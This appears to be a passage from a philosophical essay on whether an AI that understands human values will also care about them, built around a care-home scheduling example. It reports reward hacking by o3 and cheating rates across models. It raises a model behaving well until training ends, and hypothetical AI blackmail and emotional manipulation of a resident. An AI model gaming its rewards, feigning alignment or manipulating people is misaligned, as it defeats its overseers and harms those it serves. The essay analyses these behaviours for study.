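Suppose the committee settles on £12 for each unwelcome waking, and the managers write that into the objective. The six o'clock plan now totals £65,800 and letting people sleep totals £62,000, so the system should let them sleep. Whether it does depends on whether this objective really drives its choices. The system might understand how much Ana dreads six o'clock and still wake her. A nurse who understood this would usually leave her in bed, but the nurse also wants to spare Ana, and a machine might not.

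### Belief and desire

Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that reason alone never moves anyone to act. We use reason to work out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, or what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and if he didn't care about paying them, the total would not move him to act. A carer may likewise learn that early waking distresses Ana, but this will change what she does only if she already minds about Ana's distress, or about something connected with it.

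Hume also argued that a desire can't be false, because it doesn't represent anything. Reasoning can remove a desire only by correcting a belief it is based on. If Ben wants a pear because he thinks it is ripe, he will stop wanting it when he learns that it isn't. But someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched could have all his facts right.

Philosophers now often put the point in terms of *direction of fit*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) explains. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is directed at making the world fit it. If Ana is awake, a carer who believes she is asleep is mistaken, but a carer who wants her to be asleep is not.

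Hume's opponents point out that people who resist a temptation usually say they believed giving in was wrong, and don't mention a desire. One of them, Russ Shafer-Landau, describes a student who enrols in law school because she thinks she wants to be a lawyer, then discovers that she doesn't want to be one. If she never had the desire, her belief seems to have moved her by itself. Hume's defenders answer that she probably wanted something else, such as the prestige or her parents' approval. Hume thought people often mistake calm desires, such as kindness to children, for reason, because they can hardly feel them.

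The encyclopedia leaves the dispute open. The dispute matters less for a simple planning system than for people, because the designers can see how the system's beliefs affect its plans. The estimate that thirty residents will hate six o'clock is a number in memory, and it has no effect on the timetable until the program multiplies it by *v*.

### Would moral knowledge be different?

Moral *internalists* hold that nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without at least some motivation to do it. Their main argument is that this explains why people's motives follow their moral judgements so reliably. A woman who protests outside an abortion clinic will probably stop going if a friend convinces her that abortion is permissible. Internalists say the new judgement itself changes her motives. *Externalists* say she already had a separate desire to do what is right, and now has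 a different view of what that requires.

The *amoralist* is a difficult case for internalists because she seems to make moral judgements but is indifferent to them. Internalists usually reply that she isn't really making moral judgements, and that when she calls something wrong, she means only that other people call it wrong.

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* discusses Olle Häggström's attempt to apply internalism to a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. If there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence could presumably discover them. If internalism is also true, discovering them would motivate it, so it would have to be at least somewhat moral. Many specialists accept one or other of these premises. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of those who work on the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism,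 while 41% favoured internalism and 45% externalism.

Dung answers by treating the machine as internalists treat the amoralist. Internalism allows that a system could say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone. It implies only that the system wasn't making a genuine moral judgement when it said so. Likewise, Ana would still be up at six even though an internalist could insist that the planning system had never truly judged that she ought to sleep.

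*Against Coercion* (2026) makes a prediction with the same weakness. It argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the true moral values whether or not its designers want it to. But calling a system a genuine moral agent assumes that it responds to moral reasons, which is what was in doubt. The predicted outcome would also be only partly good for the managers, since a system that had found the correct value of *v* might ignore their £12.

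### Intelligence and goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the best-known statement of the view that intelligence doesn't determine goals, which he called the *orthogonality thesis*. He argued that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A satellite navigation system that can find the route that causes the least carsickness can use the same maps and arithmetic to find the one that causes the most. Bostrom's standard example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

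He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a system that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent could have other desires strong enough to override the motivation those beliefs provide, or could become extremely intelligent without acquiring them.

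Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument for danger from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses, much as the popular argument about feelings does with "subjective". The machine that people fear losing control of has *general* intelligence, like ours but greater, whereas the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to pursue goals that are taken as given. They argue that a man brought up to count grains of sand could ask himself whether it was worth doing, and that a more intelligent being should be able to ask the same question.

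Dung replies that being able to reconsider a goal doesn't give a system a motive to change it. A system that wants only paperclips can see that if it starts to want something else, there will be fewer paperclips. This is convincing for a system with a single fixed goal. When people revise their goals, it is often because those goals conflict, and a machine with conflicting goals might do the same. Dung suggests that the human counterparts of a final goal may be drives such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't talk themselves out of.

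Other critics think intelligence can't develop without values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's needs, so what it learns depends on what it needs. That is a good reason to expect an evolved intelligence to have values of some kind, but not to expect it to have ours. The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more relevant suggestion, which Dung discusses. He thinks learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, so developers couldn't easily remove the second without damaging the first. He doesn't claim this makes an immoral superintelligence impossible.

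Existing systems give the thesis some support. Dung observes that developers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles endlessly because doing so earned points. Dung leaves open whether this also holds for systems that can do a wide range of difficult things in the real world, because training with some rewards may not produce such abilities.

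The thesis is also weaker than people often make it sound. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* argues that defenders of the thesis make the case that something is possible, then rely on the claim that it is likely. If Bostrom is right, a system could know what Ana values and ignore it, but how likely that is depends on how developers give systems their goals.

### The genie that knows

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore (2014) argues that one often-repeated version of the story doesn't make sense. In that version, programmers tell a superintelligent machine to maximise human happiness, and it forces everyone onto a dopamine drip. He argues that a machine clever enough to be unstoppable would know that its reasoning could go wrong. When the programmers told it that they had meant nothing of the kind, it would have excellent evidence of such an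 error. To go ahead anyway, it would have to treat its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they weren't.

Loosemore had been saying this online for some time before the paper, and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already replied in a 2013 post, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand what its programmers had meant, but argued that it would act on the objective they wrote at the start, when they understood human values imperfectly. Its later understanding would not change that objective. The programmers might add an instruction to adopt better values once it was clever enough to work them out, but they would have to write that instruction in code too, and could get it wrong in the same way.

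Bensinger's argument is stronger, for Hume's reason. Loosemore treats the drip as a mistaken conclusion, but the machine need not believe anything false. It may correctly believe both that the drip gets the highest score and that the programmers will hate it, so telling it that they hate it adds no information. If the machine doubts its own reasoning, it will check whether the drip gets the highest score and find that it does.

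Loosemore's other argument is harder to dismiss. Developers could build in *checking code*, which compares each plan with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, had granted that this was a good idea but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check with people before acting would rewire their brains without checking first. He is right if the rule is "do nothing that the programmers haven't approved", because nobody approved the surgery. But if the machine is told to increase satisfaction, Yudkowsky is right, because the surgery does that. Either way, the programmers have to build the rule in. Loosemore's argument depends on the machine's intelligence supplying the rule, and he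 doesn't explain how it would.

The genie in Bensinger's post has a weighting fault, not a motivation fault, although the post's title suggests a lack of motivation. As Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, reads the post in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the machine is strongly motivated to maximise the objective its programmers gave it, and does so exactly, but it gives no weight to what they intended. The care home has the same kind of fault when its managers leave distress out of the objective.

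The machine scores results by the measure in its program, even if its programmers *said* "make people happy". If it does something else, the programmers have failed to turn their wish into that measure. The machine hasn't disobeyed, and a more obedient one would have produced an equally bad result.

### What GPT-4 changed

Barnett's main purpose was to argue that this kind of failure had become less likely. He separates three tasks that people tend to run together:

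| Task | Success at the care home | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what people value | The system can predict who will hate six o'clock | A modelling fault |
| Stating it in a form a machine can use | The written objective ranks timetables as it should | A weighting fault |
| Making the system pursue it | The system picks the timetable that the objective ranks first | A motivation fault |

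The second task requires more than the first, because a system that understands people's values might lie about them or say nothing. Barnett counts the task as done only when people can get the system's answers and use them as a measure. Researchers at MIRI had often described the task as difficult. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares said the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room was a fairly realistic picture of AI. Mickey's objective for the broom left out nearly everything else he cared about.

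In 2023 anyone could describe a flooded room to GPT-4 and ask whether Mickey wanted it. Barnett argued that GPT-4 was on the way to an adequate solution to the second task, because it answered such questions about as sensibly as an ordinary person and generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said. He did not claim that it cared about human values.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting people. The hard part, he said, had always been getting something into its preferences, and better predictions would help with that no more than smoother ball bearings would help with a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered, fairly, that he hadn't accused anyone at MIRI of denying that AI would understand people. His point was about the second task, but Yudkowsky had replied about the first and third.

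The two also disagree about Yudkowsky's older essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In it, a man in a wheelchair wants to save his mother from a burning building. He has a device that makes chosen outcomes more likely, but it doesn't understand English, so he tells it to maximise her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body a long way. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note complaining that people were citing the essay as proof that he had expected machines to find human values hard to understand. He wrote that the example isn't about an AI and is meant to show that human values take a lot of information to describe, which matters because all of it has to get into what a superintelligence *wants*.

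The note is right that the story isn't about understanding, since the device has none. But the failure is in the second task, because the man writes down the wrong measure and the device follows it exactly. Barnett can therefore fairly use the story as an example of a difficulty that has since become smaller, even if Yudkowsky always thought there was a larger one behind it.

How much smaller depends on the case. Nearly everyone agrees about flooded rooms and exploding buildings, so a language model's assessment of them is good enough to use. The two managers, however, put *v* at £2 and £20. A model can produce a figure for *v*, but somebody still has to decide whose judgement the figure should follow.

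### Does knowing make wanting easier?

Barnett endorsed a commenter's summary of the remaining disagreement. A full description of human values is long and easy to get wrong if a system's goals have to contain it, but if a language model already contains it, the goal can be as short as "ask the model what is good". Another commenter replied that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers" is also short. That objection is only partly fair, because a stranger on the phone knows nothing about the decision, while a language model can be part of the system that makes it.

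A third commenter found a deeper problem. Suppose that training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the examples, and that each extra bit needed to specify a goal makes it half as likely. In a system that knows little about people, "what the residents value" might take 1,000 bits to specify and "whatever the managers sign quickly" might take 990. In a system that already has both concepts, they might take 20 and 10. Both goals are now much easier to specify, but the wrong one is still 10 bits shorter, so training still favours it by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand to one.

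These figures are invented, and they leave out what the developers can do about the wrong goal. If the training examples include timetables that managers signed but residents hated, and the developers score those low, the wrong goal no longer fits the examples. The commenter worries that some wrong goals would still fit. A system with a long-term aim of its own might recognise that it was in training and behave well until training ended.

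Another difference is that events can prove a system's predictions wrong, but not its goals. If the system wrongly predicts that Ana will sleep through the alarm, it can find out the next morning, whatever its goal is. MIRI's researchers liked to point out that people use contraceptives even though they understand that natural selection "designed" sex for reproduction.

### When a model says one thing and does another

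A bad timetable doesn't reveal which fault produced it. To show that the system knew better, the managers would need to ask it about that morning and find that it could say both who would be distressed and that the objective counted their distress. They would also need to know that it could have produced the better plan. Then they could change one thing at a time. If a clearer instruction fixes the problem, the system had misread the task. If it keeps choosing six o'clock however clear the instruction is, but switches as soon as managers start signing the other plan faster, the signature is driving its choice.

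Much of the evidence people cite is only about whether a system can model what people value. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) gives language models dilemmas from science fiction and treats their sensible answers as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. It suggests that general intelligence naturally brings common sense and makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. But the thesis allows for a superintelligence that gives excellent answers about what it ought to do. Answers to questions about fiction are evidence about modelling, and perhaps about weighting.

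"Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking", a June 2025 report from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, comes closer to answering this question. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, where it could see how the scoring worked, and in under 1% of its attempts at another set. When the researchers asked, the model rejected such methods and could explain that users wouldn't want them. On one task, it still used them in most attempts after being told not to cheat.

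The game-playing systems that went round in circles had no idea what a race was for, but o3 evidently had the relevant knowledge. Its case is the best reason to think that knowledge without motivation already happens in real systems, and not just in thought experiments about genies.

This evidence isn't conclusive. A model may give the right answer in conversation but fail to use that knowledge in the middle of a long task, as a tired nurse may forget a rule she could recite. Making the model state what the user wants just before each decision would help to test for this. If the cheating stopped, the model had been failing to use what it knew, whereas if it continued, the cheating had another cause.

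A weighting fault in training can also become a motivation fault in use, which makes it harder to say whose fault the cheating is. Suppose that during training the developers rewarded the model whenever its code passed the tests, however it managed that. The model learned what they rewarded, so the mistake was in their measure, which makes it a weighting fault. When a user later says "don't cheat", the objective is good but the model pursues something else, which from the user's side is a motivation fault. The user can't fix this by writing better instructions, but the developers may be able to by rewarding something different.

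Rates of cheating differ widely between models. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the "Frontier Hazard Tracker", a public tracker of its own safety tests, which reports how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%. These rates measure only behaviour, so they don't establish whether a model that cheated knew it shouldn't or had misread the task, or how far training explains the differences.

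If a care home's planning system made forty decisions a day and cheated in 0.8% of them, the lowest rate Gray Swan reported, it would cheat about once every three days. Most of those decisions would probably offer less incentive to cheat than a scenario written to test for cheating, so the real rate might be much lower, but the managers would still want to know which decisions the system cheated in.

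### Training on what the model already understands

*The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, a 2023 post, argues that developers can use a system's understanding of values to motivate it to act on them, even if understanding alone doesn't. Early writers on AI safety assumed that a machine might go from harmless to uncontrollable very quickly, so its makers would have to fix its goals before it understood anything. Large neural networks learn more gradually. Developers can pause training when a network has learned a concept such as human flourishing but isn't yet dangerous, then train it to pursue what that concept describes.

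*Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, is a well-known method of this kind. The developers write a list of principles in ordinary language. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft using one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developers train it on the rewritten answers. Then a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles. The developers train a reward model on these choices and use it to train the chatbot.

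A principle such as "choose the more considerate answer" would be useless to a machine without a concept of consideration. A machine that has the concept can use that one sentence to make many thousands of judgements, on cases that its writers never thought of. Training on human judgements would also need far more examples if the model had to learn what kindness was while learning to be kind.

The method's weak point is that the chatbot learns to write whatever the judging model scores as considerate, and a reply that only looks considerate to that model can score as well as one that is. The care home example has the same problem with complaints and distress. Someone also has to choose the principles, and the method will train a model just as efficiently to follow principles that leave out people's feelings.

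*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more optimistic, reporting that language models show consistently high moral understanding and are therefore much less prone to exploit mistakes in the goals people give them. That is surely true compared with the systems that went round in circles. But o3 understood and exploited such mistakes anyway, so understanding must not have been enough without the right training, and some training seems to have counteracted it.

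Language models learn human concepts such as honesty very early, from human writing. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape the models' motives. Evolution, by contrast, couldn't have shaped people's motives around a concept of genetic fitness, because for most of human history nobody had one. He also accuses pessimists of counting every case of strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, while learning nothing from the far more numerous cases in which models behave well in situations they weren't trained on.

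He nevertheless thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current models are alien underneath, and asks how much that would matter. He is criticising the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, that a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith accepts something like this for a machine that optimises the whole future as hard as it can. But he wants developers to build systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thinks their motives need not be exactly right, or especially human. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even if it sorts some odd pictures in ways no person would.

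Much depends on whether a system's refusal applies to outcomes or to its own actions. A system that tries to minimise the number of lies in the world might tell one lie now to prevent five later. Carlsmith prefers a system that checks whether each action would be a lie and, if so, rejects it. This difference decided the disagreement about rewiring the programmers. He admits that a system which also pursues a distant goal very hard may look for a way round its prohibitions that nobody thought to forbid. Whether it succeeds will depend on how strong the prohibitions are, how strongly it is motivated to reach the goal and how many other routes it has.

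A system that merely refuses to do terrible things isn't enough for the residents, because it could decline to lie, cheat or resist being switched off and still wake Ana at six. Carlsmith would answer that it should also follow the managers' instructions, including the one about unwelcome wakings, and that it could do so out of something like obedience, without valuing her sleep for its own sake. That would give her the extra hour on any morning the instruction covered. On a morning it didn't cover, such as the anniversary of her husband's death, the managers would have to predict what the system would do, and Carlsmith concedes that this is harder the less human its motives are.

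## Does caring about feelings require having them?

Searle, who drew the distinction between the two senses of "subjective", thought that no computer could care about Ana or anything else. He argued this in "What Your Computer Can't Know", his 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books. Bostrom had warned that a machine far more intelligent than people might destroy them while pursuing its goals. Searle replied that such a machine would have no goals of its own, because it wouldn't be conscious. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), which responds to the review, quotes his claim that superintelligent computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". If he was right, people have no reason to fear a machine's malice or to count on its kindness.

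### Why Searle denied that computers want anything

Part of Searle's case rests on the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who can't read Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a book of instructions. Suppose one message says that the radio is making Ana cry, and the book leads her to answer, "Then please turn it off." The answer is considerate, but she doesn't know that there is a radio or that anyone is crying. Searle argued that a computer running the same program would know no more than she does, because a program specifies how to handle symbols by their shape, not what they mean. Critics have long replied that the understanding might belong to the whole room rather than the person in it. Searle answered that she could memorise the book, work outdoors and still not understand a word of Chinese.

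Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that running a program isn't enough by itself to guarantee a mind. Searle made this point in an earlier reply to the biologist John Maynard Smith, also in The New York Review of Books, and explained that the argument doesn't show that a computer can't be conscious.

He went further in another argument, holding that computation is observer-relative, as being a paperweight is. Preston, in a paper criticising the argument, traces it to the definition of computation in terms of 0s and 1s. No voltage is a 0 or a 1 until somebody assigns it that value. The voltages in the care home's computer exist whatever anyone thinks, but they amount to a timetable for forty residents only because people treat them as one. By the same reasoning, the system has the goal of cutting costs only relative to its users.

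That last step is doubtful. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle criticised in the same review, replied in The New York Review of Books that something can depend on a relation without being a matter of opinion. Whether a substance is food depends on which organism is eating it, but sand is never food. Likewise, someone who decided that the planning system was trying to *raise* costs would wrongly predict its timetables month after month. Floridi did agree with Searle that computers can't think.

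Searle also allowed that some machines could have motives. The Hedgehog Review (2014) quotes his comparison with artificial hearts. An artificial heart duplicates the real heart's power to pump blood, which a computer model of a heart lacks. If engineers duplicated whatever in the brain produces consciousness, the resulting machine could have real desires, including malicious ones. So Searle's reassurance covers only machines that do nothing more than run programs.

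In the Hedgehog Review article, Ned O'Gorman points out that an artificial heart duplicates only some of what a heart does. It pumps, but it may not be able to skip a beat in terror. Concern for other people may also have parts that can exist separately. Perhaps a machine could notice Ana's distress and act to relieve it without anything like the pang a nurse feels.

### Harm that nobody wants

Searle accepted that only behaviour matters for many purposes, such as flying a plane. But he thought a malicious machine would need real malice, and that "without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real".

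Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, objected that the danger is in what machines do. Driverless cars can hurt people without hating them, which is why Google worked so hard to make its cars safe. Hibbard is right about the danger, but he is a little unfair when he says that Searle has it backwards in calling inner processes important and behaviour irrelevant. Searle made that remark about the project of building an artificial brain, where the inner processes are what matter.

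The philosopher David Chalmers had already answered Searle's older argument this way in *The Singularity* (2010). He proposed to measure intelligence by behaviour alone, and observed that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Bostrom took the same position in the book Searle was reviewing. As MIRI notes, he called his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia" (the felt qualities of experience), and Searle doesn't mention the passage.

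Searle's example was Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Unlike Kasparov, Deep Blue didn't know that it was playing chess or that a knight was threatening a queen, so in Searle's view it didn't literally play chess. MIRI asks us to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush us. We would want to know how good Deep Blue was at winning, and would not much care whether it was literally playing chess.

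Searle thought that a person could program robots to kill everyone in sight, but he called it unrealistic that computers would set out to destroy us because of their own beliefs and desires. Serious harm can also happen when neither the people nor the machine want it. In 2012, for example, faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million.

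The disagreement is partly about the word "motivation". Searle used it to mean a conscious state such as hatred. For the planning system, we have used it to mean whatever drives the system's choices, which may be only a number that training has made it increase. In Searle's sense, the system has no motive for waking Ana at six, but the managers still have to find out what drives the timetable and change it.

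MIRI concedes that a machine might need something like human consciousness to plan as well as people do. In that case the most capable machines would be conscious, and Searle's reason for calm would no longer apply to them. If such planning doesn't require consciousness, learning that a system was conscious would mainly affect how people ought to treat it. Someone who meets a bear in the woods needs to know how bears behave, but doesn't need to settle whether bears are conscious to stay safe.

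O'Gorman had a different reason for not feeling reassured. People already behave as though computers had beliefs and desires. At the care home, a daughter who thinks the planning system is fond of her mother might stop checking what it does.

### The argument that caring needs feeling

A machine that feels nothing can still be dangerous, but that doesn't mean it can care. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argued in "Moral Zombies" (2021) that it can't. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being physically identical to a person but without experiences. Véliz thinks algorithms are similar in that they may act as a good person would without being moral agents, meaning beings that can act for moral reasons and take responsibility for what they do.

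She argues that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt it, as Mary hadn't before the burn. Beings who feel nothing, she continues, can't value anything and so can't act for moral reasons. She says that for an algorithm a value is at most an item on a list, perhaps with a number for its importance, which fairly describes the £12 charge for an unwelcome waking.

The first claim is too strong if it means that a moral agent must have felt *pain*. People with congenital insensitivity to pain have never felt it, but we hold them responsible if they break someone's arm. Véliz could reply that they have been frightened and sad, and that any kind of suffering gives enough understanding. That is more plausible, but it implies that someone can understand pain well enough by having felt something else, and she would need to explain why knowing a great deal about pain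 isn't also enough.

Francis Heylighen gives a biological argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. A living body must constantly rebuild its own parts or die. Some conditions are therefore good for it and others bad, and evolution has given it ways of telling them apart. For example, an animal spits out a poisonous berry because it tastes bitter. Without the unpleasant taste, the animal would eat the berry and natural selection would eliminate it. Heylighen thinks that having a feeling means experiencing something as good or bad for one's own life.

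A language model has nothing comparable at stake. If the electricity fails, it stops and does nothing to restore the supply. It may write that a conversation is making it anxious, but its network is the same afterwards, and deleting the conversation removes every trace of the anxiety, whereas a person may sleep badly after an upsetting conversation. Giving the model a robot's body wouldn't be enough, in Heylighen's view, because a robot has no living body to maintain, only a battery to keep charged. He concludes that AI systems have "acquired preferences" but no inherent values.

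Even if values began this way, there may be other ways to get them. A bodily stake in one's own survival also doesn't produce concern for anyone else. A fox has feelings and inherent values in Heylighen's sense, but it still eats hens. Heylighen says that natural selection promotes selfishness. He finds this reassuring about machines, which he thinks have no drive to dominate people because they haven't had to compete for food.

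But Heylighen also describes how a machine might do harm without any such drive. In his example, a user about to lose his job asks an AI system for help, and it looks for evidence the user could use to blackmail his boss. Heylighen expects training to prevent obvious wrongs like this one.

### Moral agents and pacemakers

Heylighen thinks a system without feelings can still take ours into account. He argues that language models absorb human values from their training text along with human knowledge. A model asked to complete "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly not continue with "OK". He sees the real task as getting models to apply these values intelligently.

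His position is consistent because being a moral agent is different from being reliably guided by other people's feelings. Many pacemakers speed up the heart when the patient exerts herself. A pacemaker doesn't care whether she lives, and no one would call it a moral agent, but she can trust it with her life. If Véliz is right, the planning system can't be a moral agent either, but it could still move Ana's bath whenever her back hurts.

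Véliz's conclusion does matter when something goes wrong. If a nurse wakes Ana by mistake, Ana can blame her, and the nurse can feel ashamed and apologise. Blaming the planning system would be pointless, so the managers and developers have to answer for what it does.

Someone might still argue that feelings make people's concern reliable. Engineers chose the signal that a pacemaker responds to, but nobody can list in advance every sign that a resident is unhappy. A nurse who winces at Ana's expression will hesitate even when her instructions don't cover the situation, and she can't easily stop herself wincing. If reliable concern needs that kind of response, lacking feelings is a practical defect as well as a moral one. People who lack much of this response might show what happens without it.

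### Knowing right from wrong

People with psychopathy, a personality disorder, are callous, manipulative and often impulsive, and feel little guilt or empathy. They seem to be the clearest human example of knowing what others feel and not caring, though psychologists disagree about how much people with psychopathy know about others' feelings.

For many years the evidence suggested that psychopaths' moral understanding was incomplete. Most people, even as children, distinguish *moral* wrongs from *conventional* ones. Hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but talking in class is wrong only because there is a rule against it. Early studies found that psychopathic offenders didn't distinguish the two properly. One explanation was that other people's distress didn't trouble them, so they had never learned what makes hitting different.

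Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser challenged this in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010). They gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people. In some dilemmas, saving several people meant harming someone by direct physical contact, and in others the harm was less direct. All three groups showed the same pattern of judgements, with the direct harms judged less permissible.

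The title goes further than the evidence. Finding no difference among so few people doesn't establish that there is none. With groups of 14 and 35, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual level of significance only if the true difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations (2.8 × √(1/14 + 1/35)), which is large. The study also measured what people said about imaginary cases, so "don't care" is inferred from how psychopathic people behave elsewhere.

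Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) again tested how well prisoners distinguish moral from conventional wrongs, this time with a larger group of 109. In the older version of the test, a prisoner who wanted to make a good impression could call every act seriously wrong. The new study prevented this by telling participants that exactly half of the acts were moral wrongs. A prisoner's total psychopathy score then didn't predict how well he sorted the acts.

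*Psychopaths and blame* argues that this change also made the test easier. Intelligence explained 54% of the variance in the answers, and an intelligent prisoner could have worked out how other people use the word "moral" without seeing why hitting is worse. The part of the psychopathy score that measures lack of emotion also predicted worse sorting. So the result shows that people can do fairly well on the test with little feeling, but not that feeling is irrelevant to moral understanding.

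A meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) found that psychopathy was only weakly related to people's moral judgements, with correlations of about 0.1 to 0.2. Even a correlation of 0.2 would account for only 4% of the variation in judgements. The study by Cima and colleagues would usually have missed an effect that small. The effect also seems far too small to explain why psychopathic people lie, cheat and bully so much more than others.

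Other studies suggest where the missing difference might be. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that psychopathic traits affect what people would choose to do but not what they judge to be right. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply by reasoning in words. When the researchers asked separately about distressing someone and about physically harming them, psychopathic traits did affect people's judgements.

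*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an attempt to separate knowledge of society's rules from personal standards. Researchers asked some American participants whether they found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. If psychopathic people differed only in their knowledge, psychopathy should have been related equally to both sets of answers. The results suggested that knowledge and personal standards both play a part, so the claim that psychopathic people "know but don't care" is roughly right but oversimplified.

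### From psychopaths to machines

A person can give ordinary answers to moral dilemmas and still treat people badly, which is one more reason not to judge a machine by its answers. Dilemmas that people can solve by reasoning in words are an especially poor test of a language model, because it has learned from so much of that reasoning.

The studies don't show that a machine without feelings will behave like a psychopath. Suppose Ben's nephew is psychopathic and steals Ana's purse. His indifference explains why her tears didn't stop him, but he took the purse because he wanted the money. The planning system has no use for money. If it acts against Ana, the cause is its objective or its training, and its developers can change both, whereas no one has a comparable way of changing the nephew.

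He also has feelings. He gets angry and bored, and he enjoys spending what he steals. The main thing he lacks is a response to other people's distress. A surgeon with little sympathy for her patients may still operate with great care because she is proud of her work, but pride is a feeling too. Nobody who has no feelings at all and still acts is available for psychologists to study, so the human evidence can't settle whether concern for others could work without any feeling.

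### What people believe about feeling machines

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. Most of the public thought that an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge at a human level. There was no ability on the survey's list that most of the researchers thought required it.

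Few in either group thought that existing systems had experiences. The median researcher put the chance at 1%, and the median member of the public put it at 5%. For 2100, the medians were 70% and 60%. Only about 6% of the invited researchers took part, so their answers may not represent the whole field, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

More people in both groups agreed than disagreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without. Among the public, 59% agreed and 14% disagreed; among the researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Neither group reached a consensus on whether such systems would treat humanity more morally. Someone could hold these views and still think a therapist needs feelings, because a machine that can suffer might understand its patients better and also have its own interests to defend.

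In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller study in which 20 people talked to a chatbot called Day for a month. Day then estimated each person's values and answered questions about difficult choices as that person might. Its answers matched the participants' own 77% of the time when it drew on their conversations, and 25% of the time when it deliberately reversed their values. Afterwards, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values.

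But the participants distinguished sharply between understanding values and having them. Yun and colleagues compare a machine that only understands values to a thermometer, which measures how warm a room is without feeling warm. They call how people interpret the machine's understanding "epistemic" and whether it can have experiences of its own "ontological", although they don't use the words exactly as Searle did.

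Five of the 20 participants preferred Day's chart of their values to the one based on their own questionnaire answers, and some changed their minds about themselves after reading its reasons. Yun and colleagues warn that whatever makes a system seem understanding can also make it persuasive. A system that had learned how much Ana misses her husband could mention his name to coax her out of bed at six without feeling anything for either of them.
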